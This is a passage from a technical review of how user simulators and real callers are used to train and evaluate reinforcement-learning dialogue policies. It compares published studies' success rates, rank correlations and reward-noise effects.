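| Learned, end to end | 2.64 | 79.8% | 39.9% | 60.7% ± 6 | 3.42 |

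Shi and colleagues included each system's own simulator in their averages. The averages over the other five simulators exclude it, but the systems rank in the same order either way.

Here the agenda-based simulators produced the better systems, the reverse of the 2018 result. Shi and colleagues traced this to acts that were rare in the recordings. Their agenda had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was available, so systems trained on it got practice with that request. The learned simulators seldom made this request, so systems trained on them had little practice handling it when real users made it.

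The cross-simulator test again made the systems look worse than they were with real users. The three systems trained on the learned simulators succeeded in only 20 to 36% of dialogues with the agenda-based simulators, but two of them solved about 80% of real users' problems.

The simulator's wording affected the results. The system trained with an agenda-based simulator that used templates succeeded 97.5% of the time with that simulator, but 54.0% of the time when the same agenda used retrieved sentences. With real users, systems trained with retrieved sentences did better than those trained with templates, by 9 points for the agenda-based simulator and 4 points for the learned network. Only the 9-point difference is clearly outside the margin of error.

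Varied vocabulary doesn't explain all of these results. The simulator with generated sentences had the smallest vocabulary, 159 words against 383 for the agenda simulator with retrieved sentences, but its system did just as well with people. Readers also rated its sentences among the least fluent. Clumsy sentences and varied ones may both have helped by causing more misunderstandings in training, which templates would rarely do, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

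### Which measures put the systems in the right order

A rank correlation shows how well each measure agrees with people. With six systems, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (6 × 35)

where d is the difference between a system's rank on the measure and its rank with people. Success on the other five simulators puts three systems in exactly the place that real users did and misplaces the rest by one, one and two ranks. So Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.83. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The same calculation for the other measures that Shi and colleagues published gives:

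| Measure | Agreement with problems solved | Agreement with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the other five simulators | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Success on the training simulator | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Simulator's vocabulary | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Readers' rating of its diversity | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| Readers' rating of its coherence | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Readers' overall rating of it | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Readers' rating of how well it kept to its goal | −0.12 | −0.12 |
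| Closeness to real users' wording (low perplexity) | −0.26 | −0.14 |

Only the score on held-out simulators correlates usefully with people's ranking of the systems. With six systems, a correlation of 0.83 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and one of 0.94 or more less than 2% of the time. Neither figure is adjusted for the eight measures compared in the table. People's ranking is also imprecise, because their answers clearly separate the systems into only three levels: two near 90%, three near 80% and one near 60%.

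Testing on a single held-out simulator would have been much less reliable than testing on five. For example, the system trained on the learned simulator with templates tied for first place, at 97.5%, when tested on the learned simulator with retrieved sentences, but it came fifth with real users.

### Training on several simulators at once

A policy might do better when trained on several simulators if no single one covers all the ways people behave. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, tested this with Shi's simulators and a new one built on the language model GPT. They trained one system with a simulator picked at random from four for each dialogue, and another on the same four with more practice on whichever it handled worst. They trained a third on a single new simulator built from the merged dialogues of several sources.

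Five people each held ten dialogues with every system. Both systems trained on four simulators succeeded in 92% of dialogues (46 of 50), and the one trained on the merged simulator succeeded in 90%. The best system trained on a single original simulator, the agenda with retrieved sentences, succeeded in 84% (42 of 50). Chance could easily produce the difference between 92% and 84%. The seven systems ranked in nearly the same order with people as they did on three simulators that the group had left out of the mixture (ρ = 0.92). However, the GPT-based simulator had learned partly from dialogues produced by one of those three, so that one was not wholly unfamiliar.

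The study also repeats part of Shi's experiment. The system trained on the agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences again did better than the one trained on the agenda-based simulator with templates, and both did better than the system trained on the learned simulator with templates. But that last system succeeded only 34% of the time, whereas Shi's users scored its counterpart at 78%. The two groups counted success differently and trained their systems separately, so success rates from different small trials cannot be compared, even when the simulator is nominally the same.

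### Rewarding a simulator for passing as human

Neural simulators usually learn by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make each recorded response more probable. If a caller could reasonably have said two things, training rewards only the one in the recording. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, wanted realistic behaviour with more variation, so they added a second network, called a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a response to a given situation came from a real user. The simulator learns by reinforcement with this probability as its reward, so a response can score well even if the recorded caller said something else. Meanwhile, the discriminator continues learning to distinguish real responses from simulated ones.

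The adversarial simulator that produced the best policies scored poorly on the usual measures of fit. Its F-score was 34.0, against 49.5 for the best maximum-likelihood simulator, and its divergence from real responses was 0.89, against 0.35. But its choices were more varied, with an average entropy of 2.21, against 1.55. Entropy is zero when a simulator always makes the same choice and rises as it spreads its choices more evenly.

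The group trained five policies on each of seven simulators, six neural and one agenda-based, using 40,000 dialogues per policy. They tested every policy on all seven simulators. The table covers the three simulators whose policies were also tested with online workers. The last column gives the share of dialogues in which workers said they got all the information they wanted.

| Trained on | Six neural simulators | Agenda-based simulator | Overall | People |
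|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% | 86.6% ± 4.6 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 88.7% | 82.9% | 88.2% ± 4.4 |
| Agenda-based | 75.1% | 96.7% | 85.9% | 88.5% ± 4.4 |

Keizer and colleagues report that adversarial training raised success by 8.3 percentage points. Nearly all of this gain comes from the agenda-based test simulator, which has the same weight in the overall figure as the six neural simulators combined. If all seven had equal weight, the gain would be 2.9 points, and on the neural simulators alone it is 0.7. Keizer and colleagues also warn that their agenda-based simulator can get stuck in a loop, which may exaggerate the differences.

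With real users, the adversarial policies were 1.6 points ahead of the maximum-likelihood ones, with a margin of error of about ±6 points. They also scored higher on all four rating scales, most clearly on whether the system understood the user (4.93 against 4.61 out of 6). That difference would pass the usual significance test on its own, but not after correcting for the six questions asked. These results don't fully support the group's conclusion that the trial confirms the value of adversarial training.

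In *Domain-independent User Simulation with Transformers for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2021) reported that policies trained on their transformer-based simulator, TUS, performed about as well as those trained on an agenda-based simulator and better than those trained on another learned simulator.

### Which properties predicted success with people

The score on held-out simulators has the best support as a predictor of results with people. It matched those results well across six systems in 2019 and seven in 2023, and it predicted the better simulator of the two Kreyssig compared, if the small difference among people was real. It is useful for ranking policies but not for estimating the size of the differences between them, since gaps of 51 and 8 points in simulation shrank to about 3 and 2 with people. One likely reason is that people rephrase, repeat themselves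 and work around a system's faults, while a simulated user may keep failing in the same way. The 2023 adversarial study shows that the choice of held-out simulators also matters a great deal, so testing on several different kinds is much safer than testing on one.

Variety in the simulator's behavior is the next factor, though the evidence for it is weaker. Simulators that retrieved sentences beat those that used templates in both of Shi's matched comparisons, and the agenda-based simulator that made rarer requests beat the network-based one that neglected them. Liu's mixtures of simulators did best of all, but by a margin too small to trust. In the adversarial study, a large increase in variety brought no clear gain with real users. Covering what people actually do may matter more than scoring high on randomness, but no human trial has separated the two.

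Simulators seem to need a minimum level of consistency with their goals, but raising it further may not help. Shi's end-to-end simulator was rated 3.18 for consistency, while the others all scored at least 4.58, and it produced the worst system by a wide margin. Among the other five, the most consistent simulators produced the systems that solved the fewest problems, but their ratings are so close together that this may mean nothing.

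These studies give no evidence that a simulator's fit to recorded dialogues predicts which policies real users will prefer. Shi's best system was trained on the simulator whose wording was least like real users', and in the adversarial study a much worse fit did no detectable harm. Whether it helps to learn a simulator from data is a separate question, and the results are mixed. Kreyssig's simulator, which was learned from recordings, probably did better than hand-written rules, while Shi's learned simulators did worse.

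People's ratings of a simulator are the weakest guide to how well the systems trained on it will perform, though only Shi's study tested this. Readers correctly identified the worst simulator, but their overall ratings put the other five in almost the opposite order to the number of problems the trained systems solved (ρ = −0.9). Readers may well prefer smooth, fluent conversations even though a policy learns more from awkward ones.

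All of these rankings compare very few simulators, and chance differences between training runs can change a policy's rank. Kreyssig's five agenda-trained policies differed only in their random starting points. On the neural simulator, the best of them succeeded 71.5% of the time, while the average was 45.5%. Shi's group reports one trained system per simulator, so its margins of error cover variation among users but not among training runs.

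### Simulated users built on language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the older findings, and gives stronger evidence for training simulators on real users' data. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant against a language model role-playing as a user, and another against the same model after fine-tuning it on real users' messages. People preferred the second assistant to an untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8) and to the role-play assistant 57.3% of the time. Both preferences are statistically significant, unlike the advantage of Kreyssig's learned simulator, though again people tested assistants trained on only two simulators. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator also scored highest on every simulator in the cross-evaluation, including one fitted to conversations from a later period. However, a better score on a held-out simulator still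 doesn't guarantee better results with people, since the role-play assistant gained twelve points on one but showed no measurable gain with people.

Simulated users built on general-purpose language models can be much easier to satisfy than people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one fixed customer-service agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4 to 84.4% of users played by three leading models. Their own simulator, trained on human conversations, produced agents that did better on nine unseen simulators, but this test did not include real users. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a small human trial of two agents fine-tuned on simulated conversations, one of them with a wider range of impatient, terse or forgetful customers. In 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the wider range completed 36.4% of tasks and the other 29.5%. With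 about 120 chats per agent, the margin of error on this 6.9-point difference is about 12 points. Participants also saw one cooperative and one resistant suggested reply at every turn, which may have made them behave more like the difficult customers in the training data.

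## Policies learned directly from real callers

A policy trained on real callers can't exploit a simulator's mistakes, so comparing it with a simulator-trained policy on real users gives some idea of how much those mistakes hurt performance. For years hardly anyone could make this comparison, because the usual algorithms needed about 100,000 dialogues. Researchers managed with far fewer either by leaving the policy very little to learn or by getting more information out of each dialogue.

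### Forty-two decisions

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2002 journal article by Singh, Litman and colleagues, describes how NJFun, a telephone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey, learned its policy from real callers. The system needed an activity, a place and a time of day. Seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and whether an earlier slot had caused trouble, defined 62 possible states. In 42 of these, the policy could choose between two actions, such as asking an open or a narrow question, or confirming a value or moving on. The designers fixed everything else. This allowed 2⁴² policies, but the system had to learn about only 84 pairs of state and action.

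First, 54 AT&T employees held 311 dialogues with a version of the system that chose between the two options at random. Both options were always sensible, so callers could still complete their tasks. The researchers computed the best policy from the transition proportions in these dialogues, as most groups did at the time. Another 21 employees then tested this policy in 124 dialogues. The share of dialogues in which the system searched for exactly the right activity, place and time rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Callers' ratings did not improve.

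The gain came entirely from callers who had some practice. Task completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four of the six tasks. It fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be due to chance.

The 52% is also a weak baseline, since it comes from random choices. To compare the learned policy with standard hand-designed ones, the group looked for training dialogues that happened to follow each policy. Callers had completed 10 of the 12 that matched the learned policy, and 7 of the 11 that matched a policy of asking open questions and always confirming. But the learned policy had been computed from those same dialogues, so the comparison favours it. New callers using the learned policy completed 64% of their dialogues, the same proportion as the 7 out of 11 for the hand-designed policy. The NJFun results are therefore evidence that a learned policy beats random choices,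 but they don't show that it beats a good hand-written one.

The table of proportions was itself a crude user simulator, and its estimate that the learned policy would complete about 77% of tasks was 13 points too high. With so few dialogues, some actions look better than they are by chance, and an optimiser tends to pick those actions. Chance differences between the two groups of callers may also explain part of the gap.

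### Sharing evidence between similar states

In 2010, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues applied Gaussian-process reinforcement learning to dialogue in *Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers*. With an ordinary Q-table, a system learns each entry separately. If it learns that offering a restaurant works well when it is 90% sure what the caller wants, it learns nothing about the 85% case if that falls under a different entry. A Gaussian process treats the Q-values as heights on one unknown surface and assumes that nearby points have similar heights.

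The program starts with a prior. Before any calls, it takes every Q-value to be normally distributed around zero. A function called the kernel sets how closely any two Q-values are related. Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, used this kernel for the continuous features of the belief b:

k((b, a), (b′, a′)) = p² exp(−‖b − b′‖² / 2ℓ²) if a = a′, and 0 otherwise

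The prior variance is p², and ℓ sets how far evidence spreads. The study used p = 4 and ℓ = 5. Because the kernel is zero for different actions, a good result with one action does not directly change the estimate for another.

Each reward then serves as a noisy measurement of the difference between two successive Q-values:

r = Q(b, a) − γQ(b′, a′) + noise

A success at the end of a call therefore also raises the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it. The program combines all the rewards so far with the prior by Bayes' rule, which gives each Q-value a new mean and a new variance. The mean is

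kᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + σ²HHᵀ)⁻¹r

where r lists the rewards, K holds the kernel values between all the points visited, k holds those between the visited points and the one in question, H takes the differences between successive Q-values, and σ² controls the noise.

Suppose the only evidence is the last turn of one successful call, which earned 20 − 1 = 19 points. With σ = 5, as in the experiments, the estimate for that action in that state rises from 0 to 16/(16 + 25) × 19 = 7.4, and its standard deviation falls from 4 to 3.1. The estimate for the same action rises to 4.5 in a state five units away and barely changes in a state fifteen units away.

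For each possible action, the program draws a random value from that action's current distribution, then takes the action with the highest value. In the example, an untried action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, so it would beat the successful action about 7% of the time. If the program tries the new action in a final turn and the call fails, that chance falls to about 4%. The program therefore explores mainly where it is uncertain. The simplest older method took a random action at a fixed rate, including actions already known to be bad, which is hard to justify with a real caller.

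A Gaussian process needs fewer dialogues than the usual grid because each turn also informs the estimates around it. A grid with 1,000 reference points and ten actions has 10,000 entries. At six or seven turns a call, 680 calls contain fewer than 5,000 turns, too few to visit every entry even once.

The Gaussian process method explains only part of the drop from 100,000 dialogues to hundreds. In simulation, Gašić and Young found that it needed 10,000 dialogues to match what a standard gradient method achieved in 100,000. The policy later trained on a few hundred calls was for an easier problem, with four features and eleven actions. It also only had to roughly match an existing policy, whereas the 100,000 dialogues were for training a policy until it stopped improving. In the 2010 simulations with that small system, the Gaussian process method learned faster than a grid-based one during the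 first 400 dialogues, but both eventually performed equally well.

### Twenty-four days of calls

In 2011, Gašić and colleagues trained a dialogue policy directly on calls from real people. Over 24 days, 252 people recruited online made 2,960 calls, with each person doing up to 40 tasks. The policy started by choosing actions at random and changed after every call. Its reward for each call was the usual 20 points if the caller judged the call successful, minus one point per turn.

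The system handled its first callers poorly. One caller who wanted a pub asked whether it allowed children, and the system gave its phone number instead. When the same caller tried to say goodbye, the system asked them to confirm that they wanted a French restaurant. Within a week, another caller got a suitable pub with its address, phone number and postcode in a few turns.

After 680 dialogues, the approval rate of the policy learned online from callers was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained to convergence on an agenda-based simulator. The comparison used the latest 400 online calls and 466 calls to the simulator-trained policy, so it could miss a difference of up to about five points. The speech recogniser got slightly more words wrong during online learning (22.9% against 20.9%), which would have put the online policy at a disadvantage.

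| | Random policy | Online learning, whole run | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Success reported by callers | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Full completion | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Complete dialogues that callers approved | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomplete dialogues that callers approved | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The simulator-trained policy looks clearly better here at least partly because the middle column includes all the early calls, when the online policy was still close to random. When the group compared calls with similar recognition error rates, the online policy in the second half of the run was again indistinguishable from the simulator-trained one.

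Gašić and colleagues suggest that the online policy failed to overtake the simulator-trained policy because the simulator, which took several person-years to build, closely resembled real users. Another possible explanation is that callers' unreliable ratings cancelled out the advantage of learning from real behaviour. The simulator only approximated callers' behaviour, but it always reported correctly whether its goal had been met.

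The run itself suggests a problem with the ratings. Performance cycled slowly, over about 1,500 dialogues, instead of settling at a maximum. Around dialogue 1,500, callers' approval and objective success also stopped rising and falling together.

### What a caller's approval rewards

The approval rates in the table account for the gap between the simulator-trained policy's full completion and its reported success:

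0.637 × 0.94 + 0.363 × 0.68 ≈ 0.85

About 25 of those 85 points came from dialogues in which the system had not delivered everything the task required.

Training a policy on callers' ratings gives it too little reward for completing the task. If the reward depended on full completion, a complete dialogue would earn 20 points more than an incomplete one of the same length. With these callers' ratings, complete dialogues average 18.8 points and incomplete ones 13.6, so the difference is only 5.2. If one extra turn, offering the phone number and postcode, raised full completion by ten percentage points, a policy trained on the accurate reward would gain 2 points and lose 1 for the turn, so it would learn to make the offer. A policy trained on callers' ratings would gain about 0.5 and still lose 1, so it would learn not to.

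The same calculation gives a difference of 10.8 points for the random policy and 7.4 for the online run. Callers' ratings therefore seem to become less informative as the policy improves, which may be one reason the online policy never stabilized.

Some of these approvals were fair, however, because a dialogue also counts as incomplete when the caller forgets to ask for something.

Gašić and colleagues tested the effect of false rewards in simulation, where they could control them. They trained one policy with errors in the user's input, at random rates between 0 and 50%, and another with a false reward 30% of the time. The false rewards lowered success much more than the input errors, which had relatively little effect. The 30% rate was realistic, since the caller's rating disagreed with full completion in 590 (30%) of 1,952 real dialogues from the trial.

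Random errors in callers' ratings would average out over enough dialogues, but a method chosen because it can learn from a few hundred dialogues doesn't have enough. Callers also give mistaken approval more often than mistaken disapproval, so more data would not remove all the error.

The group then trained one policy on all 1,952 dialogues and another on only the 1,362 in which the two measures agreed. The second policy did clearly better on the simulator. Success on the simulator depends on whether the system met the simulated user's goal, so this test favours a policy whose rewards had been checked in a similar way.

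### Callers with checked ratings

In a second trial, reported in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues used that filter from the start. They trained a policy for a more complex restaurant system, with 129 features and 16 actions, on the 1,081 of 1,274 calls in which the caller's rating matched the log. This time the policy improved smoothly. They then used new calls to test a policy trained on 1,000 dialogues.

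Gašić and Young report the same trial alongside four simulator-trained policies. The margins are one standard error.

| Training | Training dialogues | Test calls | Success reported by callers | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, callers | 1,000 | 410 | 96.8% ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Gaussian process, simulator | 10,000 | 400 | 93.5% ± 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Gaussian process, simulator | 100,000 | 397 | 91.2% ± 1.4 | 6.6 |
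| Gradient method, simulator | 10,000 | 402 | 87.3% ± 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Gradient method, simulator | 100,000 | 415 | 91.8% ± 1.3 | 6.5 |

The caller-trained policy failed in 3.2% of calls, about half the 6.5% rate of the best simulator-trained policy. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur about once in 35 trials. Unlike the 2011 result, this suggests that training on the simulator made the policy worse, though only slightly, since the best simulator-trained policy still satisfied more than nine callers in ten.

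The simulator may not account for all of the difference. The caller-trained policy learned from callers on the same online marketplace, with the same sort of tasks, as in the test, so it could adapt to that recogniser and those callers. The table also has only one policy for each kind of training, and another training run might have scored a point or two higher or lower.

The Gaussian-process policy did slightly worse with people after ten times as much training on the simulator. The drop of 2.3 points is within the range of chance, and the gradient method's policy improved with longer training. The 2013 paper suggests that the longer-trained Gaussian-process policy may have over-fitted the simulator, and Gašić and Young suggest that it may have exploited traits of the simulator that real callers don't have. Neither paper describes anything this policy did differently.

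Gašić and Young ran many simulated training sessions to choose the policy's kernel, noise level and amount of exploration. They then trained the policy only on dialogues with real callers.

### Keeping the simulator as a judge

Filtering the ratings works only if researchers know what each caller was supposed to ask for. Members of the public call with their own goals, which the system can't check against a log.

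In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) used simulated dialogues with known outcomes to train a neural network to judge from the course of a dialogue whether it had succeeded. A simulated user asks for everything in its goal, so the goal is met exactly when the user gets everything it asked for. The group expected the trained network to recognise whether real callers had got everything they asked for, too. After training on 18,000 simulated dialogues, it judged more than 93% of new ones correctly.

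Paid callers then trained policies from scratch, with the network supplying the reward. In later tests, callers reported success in 89.5% of 300 calls with these policies, compared with 84.9% of 300 calls with policies trained on filtered ratings. That difference could be due to chance, but the network also required fewer training calls, because it could use all 500 dialogues, whereas the filter needed about 850 to yield 500. Training with real callers prevents a policy from exploiting a simulated caller's behaviour, though the policy could in principle still exploit the network's mistakes.

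The following year, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, no longer used a simulator to train the model that estimates whether a dialogue succeeded. Their model was another Gaussian process, which learned from callers' ratings during the trial and allowed for errors in them. After an initial period, the system asked for a rating only when the estimated probability of success was between 15% and 85%. It asked for about 150 ratings in 850 dialogues. Between dialogues 500 and 850, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, against 87.1% for policies that used every rating as given, a significant difference.

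However, in the dialogues where the system relied on the model's rating of success, the model identified only 52% of those that callers considered failures and counted the rest as successes. It also needed a compact description of each dialogue, which another network had learned to produce from 8,565 earlier calls, far more than the policy was trained on. Because success was again measured by callers' own reports, the trial can't show whether the system met more of the tasks' requirements.

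### Starting from something better than random

Another drawback of learning from callers is that the first ones get poor service. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, proposed measuring this by adding up how far performance falls below an acceptable level over all the training dialogues. If 80% success is acceptable and a new policy manages 40% over its first 100 calls, the loss equals 40 extra failures. To reduce it, they used a hand-written policy as a teacher, which stepped in often at first and less as the learner became more certain of its choices. This reduced the early failures, but they tested it only in simulation.

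A policy can also start by imitating recorded calls. In *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016), Su, Gašić and colleagues trained a small neural network on most of 720 calls to an existing system, to copy what that system had done. The network then learned by reinforcement from 200 more calls, again with filtered ratings. Success rose from 94.5% to 98.2%, but with 110 test calls for each version, the difference is four calls and could easily be chance. The result mainly shows that imitation gave callers a good system from the first day. The policy tested on people had no simulated training, but in a separate experiment, 6,000 simulated dialogues improved the same starting policy by 1 to 8%, mostly at high error rates, where it learned to double-check what the user wanted.

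Other researchers trained policies on both simulated and real dialogues. In 2010, Gašić and colleagues suggested training a policy on a simulator and then refining it with real users. Deep Dyna-Q, a later approach, alternates between the two throughout training. It uses each real dialogue to improve both the policy and a learned model of the user, which then generates more simulated dialogues for training.

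*Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested versions of this approach on booking cinema tickets. A separate simulator stood in for the real users, so all the results are simulated. The mixed versions had four simulated experiences for every "real" one.

| Training | Success after 100 rounds | After 200 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" dialogues only | 44.7% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
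| Mixed, user model keeps learning | 54.7% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
| Mixed, user model fixed | 58.7% | 16.7% | 22.7% |

Simulated practice helped at first, but after 200 rounds the updated user model gave almost no advantage. The fixed model gave the best start of the three but then ruined the policy. The fixed model was trained on human conversations, but a program played the users in the experiment, so the mismatch may have been larger than with real people. The group proposes adding a discriminator and training the policy only on simulated dialogues that the discriminator can't confidently tell from real ones. The group reports that this kept training stable even with large amounts of simulated practice.
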